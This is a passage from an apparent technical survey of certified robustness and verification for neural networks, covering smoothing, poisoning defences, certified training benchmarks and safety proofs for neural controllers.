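Results depend on the images, the radius and how changes are measured, so there is no single record. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5, and 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at 0.75. These are the best results among the methods it compares, which may not include every strong competitor. The paper also reports 8.5% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2 with σ = 0.25. That radius is eight times σ, far more than Cohen and colleagues' formula can certify with any practical number of samples, so this figure would need some other justification.

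*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) improves on the earlier CIFAR-10 results in an established comparison, at radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. On ImageNet, methods that use diffusion models still do better, but they take 9 to 12 times as long. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise, so it can clean up the noisy copies before f labels them. Smoothing has also become practical on small devices. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) includes certificates for CIFAR-10 images computed on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

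Deterministic methods are strong when the attacker's change to each pixel is limited separately. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), Lipschitz-based methods lead on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8 levels out of 255 per pixel. These methods restrict how fast a network's output can change as its input changes, much as Szegedy and colleagues tried to do in 2013, but they build the restriction into training.

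*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) observes that smoothing typically certifies radii smaller than changes that people fail to notice.

### Poisoned training data

In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds bad examples to the training data instead of changing the network's input. A guarantee against poisoning has to cover every network that training could have produced from slightly different data.

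Voting can guarantee that a limited number of poisoned training examples won't change a prediction. Suppose a developer divides the training data into 50 parts, trains a classifier on each, and lets them vote. If each example is assigned to a part without regard to the other examples, adding one example affects only one part and so at most one vote. If 35 classifiers vote "dog" and 15 vote "cat", adding nine poisoned examples can change the result to 26 against 24 at worst, and "dog" still wins. The drawback is that each classifier learns from only a fiftieth of the data.

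Wenxiao Wang, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi presented an improved certified defence based on aggregation at a verification workshop at ICML, a machine learning conference. *DP-InstaHide*, presented at ICLR's 2021 workshop *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems*, also provides provable protection against poisoning, using differentially private changes to the training data.

### What a pixel bound leaves out

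A guarantee against small pixel changes does not cover rotation. If a photograph has a vertical edge between black and white that is 100 pixels tall, moving the photograph sideways by one pixel changes 100 pixels from one extreme to the other, so the 2-norm distance is √100 = 10. That is 20 times the radius of 0.5 at which Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images, yet nobody would notice the shift. Tilting the camera slightly has a similar effect. A verifier can cover rotation, as DeepPoly did, but only if the specification includes it.

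The bound is also irrelevant to an attacker who replaces a stop sign with a different sign. The new image is far from the old one, and the classifier may label it correctly.

A guarantee under one measure of pixel changes can be weak under another. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, give a formula for converting between norms. For an image with d values, a 2-norm radius of R guarantees robustness to changing every value at once only if each changes by at most R/√d. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a radius of 0.5 covers a change of about 0.0013 to each, or a third of one brightness level.

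### Are these threat models realistic?

Critics argue that few real attackers would limit themselves to tiny changes. Someone who uploads a banned picture, for instance, can usually crop it, recolour it or pick a different one. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) asks anyone who studies a set of attack rules for security reasons to give at least one convincing example of where those rules would apply.

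Carlini and colleagues conceded in their 2019 guidelines that norm-bounded threat models are highly limited and do not match real threats well. They defended these models because they are precise enough for researchers to make progress on. They also argued that a network that fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with fewer restrictions, so this kind of robustness is necessary though not sufficient. Some researchers study worst cases without an attacker in mind, for example to find failures too rare for random tests to reveal.

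Cullen and colleagues also object that researchers certify clean images whose labels are known, while a deployed system receives images that someone may already have altered. The system can certify a wrong label as easily as a right one, so the certificate cannot show whether an attack has taken place.

That is true, but the certificate still has some use. Distance is the same in both directions, so if the received image has a certified radius of 1 and the attacker could change the original by less than 1, the original would have received the same label, although that label may have been wrong from the start. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label stays the same under an attacker with a known limit, so the disagreement is mostly about whether anyone can know such a limit in practice.

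Certificates can help an attacker by showing where there is no point in searching, so Cullen and colleagues recommend revealing them only to trusted users. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) found in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* that when an attacker can only send queries to the classifier, the smoothing settings that give high certified robustness are very different from those that stop real attacks while preserving accuracy.

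The word "certified" may mislead. As *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) explains, security engineers call a compiler certified if somebody has proved that it always translates programs correctly or reports an error. A certified classifier guarantees much less, only that its label stays the same within some distance of an input.

Cullen and colleagues argue that partial protection could leave people less secure than no protection, because those who trust a "guarantee" may neglect other precautions. They call for research on this behaviour but don't present evidence that it happens.

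## Training networks that can be verified

Most of the methods described so far take a network that has already been trained. Machine learning researchers also change the training so that the resulting network is easier to verify.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the network's scores move away from the correct answer. A robust network should have a low loss even at the worst input within δ of each training example. Finding that input is as hard as verification, so researchers compute a lower or upper bound on the worst-case loss instead.

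Adversarial training estimates it from below. It attacks each training image and uses the loss at the altered image that the attack finds. A stronger attack might find a worse image, so a low loss proves nothing. Certified training estimates the worst case from above, using a verifier's own method. For each wrong label, the verifier computes a lower bound on the correct label's lead, and the training program calculates the loss as if these bounds were the real leads. Therefore

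loss under attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss from the verifier's bounds.

The verifier computes its bounds from the network's weights by ordinary arithmetic, so the training program can differentiate the bounds and adjust the weights to tighten them. Control researchers train safety certificates the same way.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares adversarial and certified training on the same seven-layer architecture. The adversarially trained network classified 88.67% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and withstood a strong set of attacks on 72.41%, when the attacks could change each colour value by up to 2 levels out of 255 (written 2/255). But α,β-CROWN could not verify the network's robustness on any of the first ten images, even with 1,000 seconds for each. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) calls such networks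 "robust but not certifiable". After certified training, the network classified 79.21% of images correctly and withstood the attacks on 68.39%, but its certified accuracy was 65.08%.

### Training on intervals

The simplest form of certified training is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes intervals through the network layer by layer. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that these bounds can be very loose for ordinary networks, but the network can adapt during training until the bounds are tight.

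To see how, replace the weight on x2 in the running example with an adjustable number w:

y = ReLU(x1 + w·x2) + ReLU(x1 − w·x2).

The original network has w = 1. For every w from 0 to 1, the true maximum of y is 2, but interval analysis gives an upper bound of 2 + 2w, which is 4 for the original network. If training uses gradient descent to lower this bound, w decreases to 0, even though the true maximum stays the same. The network is then 2·ReLU(x1), and interval analysis gives its exact range, [0, 2].

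This network ignores x2. When x1 = 0, the original network outputs |x2|, so it can distinguish (0, 1) from (0, 0), while the new one outputs 0 for both. If x2 matters for the correct answer, the ordinary part of the loss favours a larger w, so training settles on a value in between. Interval arithmetic does not account for the cancellation of the two x2 terms, so training on intervals favours networks that depend less on such cancellations, even when the cancellations are useful.

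Training for the full δ from the start is unstable, so Gowal and colleagues increased δ gradually from zero while shifting from the ordinary loss towards the interval loss. On three standard image collections, their networks had higher certified accuracy than networks trained with more sophisticated methods. They also trained the largest network that had, at the time, been proved to have useful bounds on a reduced-size version of ImageNet, although its certified accuracy at δ = 1/255 was only 6.13%.

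### Training on tighter bounds

Wong and Kolter had already trained networks on their dual bound in 2017. In the example with the adjustable weight, their upper bound is 2 + w. Proving y < 2.5 therefore requires training to bring w below 0.5, compared with 0.25 for intervals. The tighter bound lets the network depend more on x2, so one would expect more accurate networks that are just as easy to verify.

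CROWN-IBP, published in 2020, combines the two approaches. It uses intervals for the inner layers and CROWN's linear bounds for the output, which takes less computation than using linear bounds throughout. It then moves gradually to intervals alone, by computing the loss from

β·(CROWN-IBP bound) + (1 − β)·(interval bound)

and lowering β from 1 to 0 during training.

### Why looser bounds often train better

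Training with tighter bounds usually produced worse networks in experiments. For *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same networks with five kinds of bound, then verified each network with the bound used to train it. The table gives the percentage of test images they could certify. They measured tightness separately, by how much each bound could prove about one normally trained network as δ increased. A higher score means a tighter bound.

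| Bound used in training | Tightness | MNIST digits, δ = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Continuous | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8 | 29.0 | yes | yes |
| Symbolic intervals, as in ReluVal | 1.76 | 83.7 | 20.0 | no | yes |
| CROWN-IBP with β fixed at 1 | 2.15 | 75.4 | 24.3 | no | no |
| DeepZ, Wong and Kolter | 3.00 | 69.8 | 22.8 | yes | no |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2 | out of memory | no | no |

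Tighter bounds sometimes beat intervals, but none did so consistently. On one network for classifying clothes, CROWN-IBP with β fixed at 1 certified 41.1% of images, while intervals certified 40.4%.

The cause must lie in the search for good weights. With the same weights, a strictly tighter bound certifies at least as many images as a looser one, so the best weights for the tighter bound are at least as good as the best weights for the looser one. Symbolic intervals are strictly tighter than plain ones and still did worse, which means that gradient descent failed to find weights that would have done at least as well.

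Jovanović and colleagues offer two explanations, listed in the last two columns of the table. One is continuity. CROWN and DeepPoly choose the lower line for each ReLU by a rule, and a tiny change in the weights can switch the choice. In the running example, adding a small positive constant to the input of each ReLU changes the line from r ≥ 0 to r ≥ z, and the lower bound on y drops from 0 to almost −2. The slope just before the jump doesn't reflect this drop, so a gradient descent step can cross the jump and reach worse weights.

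The other explanation is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If one shifts the first layer's weights by a single adjustable amount, interval bounds are piecewise linear in that amount. DeepZ's bounds contain the slope u/(u − l), whose denominator depends on the weights, and these fractions multiply from layer to layer. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the bound can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

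The table shows only a correlation, but Jovanović and colleagues also tested continuity more directly. They deliberately loosened interval bounds to create versions that were about equally tight but had different numbers of jumps. With few jumps, training on digits gave a certified accuracy of 78.3%. As the number of jumps increased, this fell to 75.6%, 68.0%, 24.9% and then 11.3%, which a network can achieve by always answering "1". A version with no jumps was looser and reached only 73.4%, so tightness does help when the loss is smooth enough.

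Making a bound both tight and free of jumps is difficult. Jovanović and colleagues tried many modified bounds, but removing the jumps often made a bound looser or introduced new jumps, and none did better than interval bounds. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) keeps the bound unchanged and smooths the loss by averaging it over small random changes to the weights.

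### Mixing attacks with bounds

A different way to relieve the pressure on the network is to make the loss less pessimistic. MTL-IBP, which De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, simply mixes the two kinds of training:

loss = (1 − c)·(loss under attack) + c·(loss from interval bounds), with c between 0 and 1.

If the loss in the running example is y itself, a successful attack finds the true maximum of 2 for any w, so the mixture is 2 + 2cw. With c = 0.1, the gradient that lowers w is only a tenth as large as in pure interval training.

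The mixture may be lower than the worst-case loss, so a low value no longer guarantees that the worst-case loss is low. A separate verifier must then prove robustness, and De Palma and colleagues used branch and bound for this. The best c depends on how effective the verifier is. On CIFAR-10, the best c was between 0.001 and 0.01 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, but around 0.5 at 8/255, where branch and bound is less effective. SABR, a related method, computes intervals only for a small box around the image that an attack finds.

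Such mixtures work because they can be tuned over a wide range. Researchers had assumed the reason was that they approximate the worst-case loss more closely. De Palma and colleagues tested this by estimating the worst-case loss with branch and bound, and the networks with the best results were not those whose training loss came closest to the estimate. Training on a loss above the estimate helped at 2/255, and training on one below it helped at 8/255.

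Melis and colleagues replaced the attack part of the loss with a term that trains the network to give an attacked image the same label probabilities that an adversarially trained "teacher" gives the original. They left the interval part unchanged. The teacher has to be robust for this kind of method to work. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reports that, in a similar scheme, using a normally trained teacher gave lower certified accuracy than using no teacher.

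### Results in 2026

The six image classifiers with the 2,994 timeouts mentioned earlier were trained with MTL-IBP, and the 2026 competition included a benchmark built from these classifiers. Ladner and colleagues report how each classifier performed on 10,000 test images. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Images and δ | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
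|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the normal network's, but verification also timed out 775 more times on the wide network, so it may be no less robust.

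The benchmark has ten images per network, chosen to cover a range of difficulty, and 18 of the 60 had timed out in the original run. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples, and Vibecheck solved 33. SuperSimple, which does not split into cases, found 11 counterexamples but proved nothing, so even networks trained for verification can need a strong verifier.

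Other recent results are close to these. The next table gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy, using figures collected by Melis et al. and De Palma et al.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 46.29 / 33.38 | 25.62 / 17.93 |
| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |
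| Melis and colleagues | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

The competition's networks have the highest certified accuracy at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet. At 8/255 the ReLU networks of Melis and colleagues do slightly better, but SortNet, from 2022, is well ahead of both. SortNet is one of the Lipschitz-based methods mentioned earlier and doesn't use ReLUs. If no input value changes by more than δ, none of its scores can either, so the label can't change when the top score leads by more than 2δ. *Lipschitz Thinking* explains that such designs are limited because a small lead gives only a tiny certified radius.

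Accuracy differences of a percentage point or less may not mean much. *CTBENCH* (2024) retrained many methods under the same conditions and found that the advantage of recent methods shrank considerably once the older ones were properly tuned. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched for each method's best trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy. Better tuning raised CROWN-IBP's standard accuracy at radius 2/255 to almost six points above the best published result. At 8/255, plain IBP still gave some of the best trade-offs, and the paper concludes that progress at larger radii has stalled.

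They also criticise the common practice of tuning a method on the same test images used to report its accuracy. When they tuned on images held out from the training set instead, every method did worse on CIFAR-10. Part of the drop may be because this left a fifth fewer images for training, but published figures are probably somewhat too high.

### Is the loss of accuracy inherent?

Good classifiers label well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 57% for the certified networks at 8/255. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable if images of different classes lie close together. If a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog differ by less than 2δ in every pixel, some image lies within δ of both, so no classifier can be robust and correct at both.

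In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) try to calculate how much requiring robustness lowers the accuracy a classifier can reach. Some images are ambiguous, such as a blurry animal that could be a cat or the back of a dog, so even the best possible classifier makes some mistakes. Requiring it to give the same label to every image in a neighbourhood spreads the ambiguity to nearby images and raises the minimum error. For CIFAR-10, they estimate that certified accuracy cannot exceed 67.49%, compared with a best result of 62.84% in 2023. That result is typical of work at a perturbation radius of 2/255, and the best competition network is now within 1.5 percentage points of the supposed limit.

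The estimate may be too low. The adversarially trained network of Melis and colleagues withstood attacks on 72.41% of images at 2/255. If the limit applies at that radius, the attacks must have missed counterexamples for about 5% of the test images, which is possible. But people label far more than two-thirds of such images correctly, and their answers stay the same under changes of 2/255 because they can't see them.

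Other evidence suggests that the bounds are responsible. Mirman and colleagues blame the limits of interval analysis, though suitable networks can exist. The earlier example, 2 − ReLU(2 − y), is one. It still depends on x2, but gradient descent on w alone cannot reach it because it needs an extra unit.

Better training has raised standard and certified accuracy together, which is the strongest evidence that much of the loss in standard accuracy was avoidable and not caused by an inherent trade-off. From plain IBP to the best competition network at 2/255, standard accuracy rose by 16 points and certified accuracy by 10. On TinyImageNet the gains were about 15 and 9 points.

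The case is less clear at 8/255, where standard accuracy rose by almost nine points but certified accuracy hardly changed. ReLU networks reach a certified accuracy of about 35% at this radius, which is not a fundamental limit, since SortNet reaches 40.39%. Adversarial training results suggest that standard accuracy could also be higher. The teacher that Melis and colleagues used at this radius had a standard accuracy of 73.55% and withstood attacks on 41.99% of images, though nobody has proved how robust it is.

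At 8/255, their certified network withstood attacks on 36.69% of images, and the verifier had already certified 35.84%, so a better verifier could raise this network's certified score by at most 0.85 percentage points. Better verifiers could still help indirectly, by making it practical to verify the more accurate networks that result from training with less weight on the interval bounds.

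## Proving a machine safe over time: robotics and control

Each property that Katz and colleagues wrote for the ACAS Xu networks concerns a single piece of advice. But when an aircraft follows that advice, it moves, and the network computes its next advice from the new position. Because each output affects the next input, a series of outputs that each look acceptable can still lead to a collision.

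Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe a test of this in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* for VerticalCAS, a related system that tells pilots when to climb or descend. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder and is already descending. The two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for the next ten seconds. If the pilot always picks the middle acceleration of those that fit the advice, the aircraft is safe at initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second, but not at 25.5 or 28.5. If the pilot always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder, 22.5 is unsafe too. The networks are the same in every case, so no property of the networks alone could distinguish the safe cases from the unsafe ones.

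A proof therefore has to cover the whole loop. The state x lists what one needs to know to predict the machine's motion, such as positions and speeds. The controller turns the state into an action u, and a model of the physics, called the dynamics, gives the next state x'. A very small example is

x' = x + u, where u = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x).

Here x could be a cart's position relative to a mark on the floor. The control u equals −0.5x whether x is positive or negative, so each step halves the cart's distance from the mark.

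### Reachable sets, Lyapunov functions and barrier functions

The reachable set contains every state the system can get to from a given set of starting states. If the cart starts anywhere in [−1, 1], it is in [−0.5, 0.5] after one step and in [−0.125, 0.125] after three. Computing these sets can prove that a machine avoids an obstacle or arrives somewhere in time, but only for the number of steps computed.

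A Lyapunov function proves stability, which here means that the system settles at a target state. It works like a measure of energy. The function V must be zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and each step must lower it:

V(x') < V(x) for every x except the target.

For the cart, V = |x| works because V falls by 0.5|x| at each step. The argument also needs a set of states that the system cannot leave. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states that lead to the target, and a proof usually covers only part of it.

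A barrier function proves safety, in the sense that the system never leaves a set of safe states. The function h is zero or positive on the safe states and negative elsewhere. For a machine that moves continuously, the condition is

dh/dt ≥ −α·h wherever h ≥ 0, for some α > 0.

So h may fall, but only more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and never below h(0)·e^(−αt). The cart moves in discrete steps, so it stays safe if every safe state leads to another safe state. This is true for h = 1 − |x|, whose safe states are [−1, 1].

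Both kinds of function give guarantees for all future time, because the condition covers one step from any state in the region and so applies again after every step. But staying in a safe region and settling at a target are different guarantees. If the cart's controller always output 0, the cart would stay in [−1, 1] forever but never settle at the mark. A machine can also hit something on the way to settling at its target.

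### Following the states step by step

Reachability tools usually compute an over-approximation, and in a closed loop they have to use it as the next set of starting states, so the error can grow with each step. Take interval arithmetic. If x lies in [−1, 1], then ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie in [0, 1], so u lies in [−0.5, 0.5] and x' in [−1.5, 1.5]. This interval is too wide because the analysis ignores that u always pushes the cart back towards the mark. The next step starts from the wider interval and enlarges it again. A zonotope with DeepZ's ReLU rule preserves part of the relationship between u and x, and gives [−0.75, 0.75] for the first step. The table shows each method's bound on the cart's distance from the mark.

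| Steps | True distance | Zonotope | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.056 | 57.7 |

All three columns are sound, but the intervals suggest that the cart might keep moving away from the mark. The zonotope bound shows that the cart approaches the mark, though after ten steps the bound is still more than 50 times too large.

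A real machine keeps moving between its controller's readings, which adds another source of error. The controller typically reads the state at fixed intervals, say every 0.1 seconds, and holds its action until the next reading, while the machine moves according to differential equations. For each interval, a verification tool has to enclose the network's outputs for a whole set of states, then enclose every path the machine could take until the next reading.

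NNV, from Vanderbilt University, does this with star sets. According to Tumlin and colleagues, the physical models it supports include linear and nonlinear differential equations and systems that switch between several sets of equations. CORA, short for "Continuous Reachability Analyzer", uses polynomial zonotopes, which allow products of noise terms and so can have curved edges. It starts by simulating random runs. If one violates the specification, CORA repeats that run with sets, because an ordinary simulation has numerical errors and so does not prove the violation.

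### ARCH-COMP 2026

ARCH-COMP is a friendly competition for tools that verify physical systems, and its category for neural network controllers ran for the eighth time in 2026. The four competing tools were CORA, immrax, JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN to control loops. NNV had competed in earlier years. The table gives the best result any tool achieved on each of the 12 benchmarks.

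| Benchmark | State variables | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | proved |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | proved for all three controllers |
| Unicycle | 4 | proved |
| VerticalCAS | 3, plus the last advice | depends on the start; pilot's behaviour fixed |
| Single pendulum | 2 | proved |
| Double pendulum | 4 | proved for one controller, false for the other |
| Airplane | 12 | false |
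| Attitude control | 6 | proved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | proved |
| Robot navigation | 4 | proved for both controllers |
| Cart-pole | 4 | proved only from a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | proved only from a smaller starting set |

These controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, but analysing them precisely still took a lot of computation. CROWN-Reach had to split the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. CORA proved the same property in 33 seconds, while JuliaReach could prove it only for a starting set a hundredth as wide in each direction. As with image classifiers, training affects how hard a controller is to verify. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a navigation controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but about two seconds for one trained using whole sets of states.

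The two benchmarks that no tool fully solved have only four state variables each, so size alone does not explain the difficulty. The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in the ten-second test, and each action can add error. In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft must stay within a speed limit that rises with its distance from another spacecraft. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear limit. But they also report that CORA's reachable set "explodes over time" while the simulated runs look stable, which would make almost any specification hard to verify.

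The tools settled essentially the same problems as in 2025, though JuliaReach became much faster on several of them. On the double pendulum its time fell from 40 minutes to 14.

### The whole loop as one network

Lyapunov and barrier functions avoid the accumulation of errors because their conditions look only one step ahead. They also make it possible to use a general network verifier. One builds the controller, the dynamics and the safety certificate into a single function and asks the verifier about its output. For the cart, that function is

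1. r1 = ReLU(x) and r2 = ReLU(−x)
2. x' = x − 0.5·r1 + 0.5·r2
3. D = ReLU(x') + ReLU(−x') − r1 − r2.

The first two terms of D sum to V(x'), and r1 + r2 is V(x), so D is the change in V. The whole loop is now a network with one input and one output, and "D < 0" is an ordinary output condition that a verifier can check without any information specific to the cart.

The property is false on [−1, 1] because D = −0.5|x| is zero at x = 0, but this counterexample is harmless because the cart is already at its target. States very close to the target are also a problem, since the slightest looseness in a bound on D exceeds the true margin. The usual remedy is to exclude a small region, say |x| < 0.01. For x in [0.01, 1], linear bounds give x' = 0.5x and therefore D ≤ −0.005, and the negative side is the same. This proves that the cart gets within 0.01 of the target after finitely many steps, but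 not that it stays there, because a machine that moves in steps could jump out again. That requires a separate check, which is easy here because every step halves the distance.

Real systems need more than this. Verifiers accept boxes as input sets, but the set of states that a Lyapunov function protects is usually curved. The solution in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* is to check, for every x in a box B, that

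either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) and x' is in B,

where ρ and κ are positive constants and κ is less than 1. States with V(x) ≥ ρ pass automatically. From any other state in the box, V shrinks by at least a fixed proportion and the next state is still in the box, so the same argument applies again. All of these states therefore lead to the target.

The same method covers machines that move continuously, where the condition involves the slope of V. α,β-CROWN adds the slope calculation to the function and bounds its steps like any others. Disturbances such as wind become extra inputs. If a disturbance of up to 0.1 pushes the cart at every step, then |x'| is at most 0.5|x| + 0.1, and V is certain to fall only when |x| is above 0.2. The proof then shows that the cart approaches a zone within 0.2 of the mark, which is the most one can expect when the disturbance never stops.

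### Learning a controller together with its proof

Someone still has to find the Lyapunov function V. In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao trained a neural network for V together with the controller. An SMT solver looked for states that violated the Lyapunov condition, and the training program added those states to its data and kept training. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024), Yang, Dai and colleagues explain that the solver limited this approach to simple controllers. They also report errors and trouble reproducing the results beyond two state variables.

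Earlier methods, including that of Chang and colleagues, were also stricter than necessary. They required V to fall everywhere in the chosen region, then kept the largest set of the form V < ρ that fitted entirely inside it. Yang and colleagues show how this can exclude safe starting states, using a two-dimensional system much like the cart, in which each step moves the state a tenth of the way to the target. Every start in the square [−1, 1]² is safe, but with V equal to the squared distance from the target, the older method certifies only the largest circle inside the square, which covers 79% of the square's area. The either-or condition that Yang and colleagues introduced certifies the whole square.

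They also replaced the SMT solver during training with quick gradient-based attacks, and ran α,β-CROWN only on the finished networks. The largest system was a simplified quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane and senses its surroundings with six lidar beams. Its controller does not receive the true state, so a second network estimates it, and the estimation errors count as extra state variables, for a total of eight. This was the first stability proof for a neural controller that works from sensor readings instead of the full state. The proof took 8.9 hours, although the controller had only two hidden layers of eight neurons.

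*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies certified training to the same problem. Its method, CT-BaB, divides the box of states into pieces, trains on a provable bound on the violation in each piece, and splits the pieces that remain hard. An extra term in the loss rewards a large region, because training could otherwise meet the condition by shrinking the region to almost nothing. The verifier then starts from the pieces left over from training.

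The next table compares the two methods. Each region's volume is in the units of that system's state variables, so volumes are comparable only within a row. The last column gives the share of the box that CT-BaB's region fills.

| System | State variables | Yang et al.: time, region | CT-BaB: time, region | Share of box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s, 239 | 1.8 s, 505 | 88% |
| Path tracking | 2 | 39 s, 18.3 | 3.0 s, 20.8 | 58% |
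| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 94 s, 6.3 | 5.3 s, 12.2 | 52% |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h, 3.3 | 49 s, 54.4 | 1.0% |
| Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8.9 h, 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.8 h, 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% |

For the lidar quadrotor, the region has 164 times its previous volume but still fills only about a thousandth of the box. The differences in width are much smaller, because volume changes quickly with width in eight dimensions. A region about 1.9 times as wide in every direction has 164 times the volume, and one that spans 43% of the box in every direction fills about a thousandth of it.

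The amount of computation is a more serious limit. Training on this system ended with about 20 million pieces, 94% of them already proved, but α,β-CROWN still had to examine 2.7 billion more cases. When it started from the whole box instead of these pieces, it had not finished after 12 hours. Shi and colleagues tested only systems with few state variables, and suggest that splitting on activations inside the network might allow larger ones.

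A mistake in defining the region can also undermine a proof. Yang and colleagues found one in the published code of a baseline they had used, a 2023 method by Junlin Wu and others. For a drone with six state variables, the code was meant to exclude only states in which every variable was below 0.1 in absolute value, but it excluded all states in which at least one was. If all six variables range from −1 to 1, that removes nearly half of the states. After the developers fixed the code, training on the drone no longer succeeded.

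Controllers have since become standard test problems for general verifiers. The 2025 neural network verification competition included a benchmark called cersyve, from researchers at Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon University. Kaulen and colleagues describe its nine control tasks, each with two to six state variables and two versions of a safety certificate. Each network has between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and already includes the controller, dynamics and constraints. A verifier must prove, for every state within the given bounds, that the certificate respects the safety constraint and that the system never leaves the certified set.

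### Controllers that see through a camera

A lidar reading can be calculated from the robot's state with a formula. Yang and colleagues compute each beam's length from the quadrotor's height and tilt, so the sensor becomes part of the function they verify. There is no such formula for the pixels of a camera image, which also depend on the light, the weather and the condition of the ground.

One solution is to train a network that generates images and put it in front of the controller. The competition's LinearizeNN benchmark does this for a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, and produces an image. Combined, the two networks have four inputs instead of one per pixel, and a verifier can check the steering for a range of positions at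 once.

The proof then covers every image that the generator can produce from those inputs, but not a shadow or a patch of snow that the generator never learned to draw. Another benchmark, cGAN, offers a partial check. Its generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance, a second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier must show that the two distances roughly agree. But the second network is also learned, so it could share the generator's mistakes.

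### The model and the machine

Even without a camera, these proofs concern a model of the machine. Suppose the cart's motor is four times as strong as the model assumes. Then x' = x + 4u = −x, and a cart that starts at 1 jumps between 1 and −1 forever, although the proof about the model is still correct. The cart settles with any motor less than four times as strong as assumed, but the proof does not show this unless it treats the motor's strength as an uncertain input.

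Timing assumptions can matter as much as physical ones. Three of the ARCH-COMP tools proved that the single pendulum's controller meets its specification when it updates its action every 0.05 seconds. The tool immrax supports only controllers that react continuously, and under that assumption it found an initial state from which the pendulum enters the safe range too late. The physics and the network were the same, but the control loops differed, so both results are correct.

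Some models of a machine's motion are learned as well. In LSNC-ReLU, another competition benchmark, a small ReLU network replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion, so verifiers don't have to handle trigonometric functions. The proof then applies to a network that approximates the equations, which themselves only approximate a real quadrotor. A bounded disturbance can cover these errors, but a verifier can't establish the bound, so somebody has to do it by measuring the machine.

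### Shields

An alternative is to leave the network unverified and check its actions while the machine runs, using a simple program called a shield that sits between the network and the motors. The shield lets an action through if the model predicts a safe next state, and otherwise substitutes a safe action.

Suppose the cart must stay in [−1, 1] and can move at most 0.5 per step. If the cart is at 0.8 and the network outputs a move of 0.5, the shield reduces it to 0.2. The shield always has a safe move available, because the cart can stand still. The guarantee therefore holds for any network, however large or badly trained.

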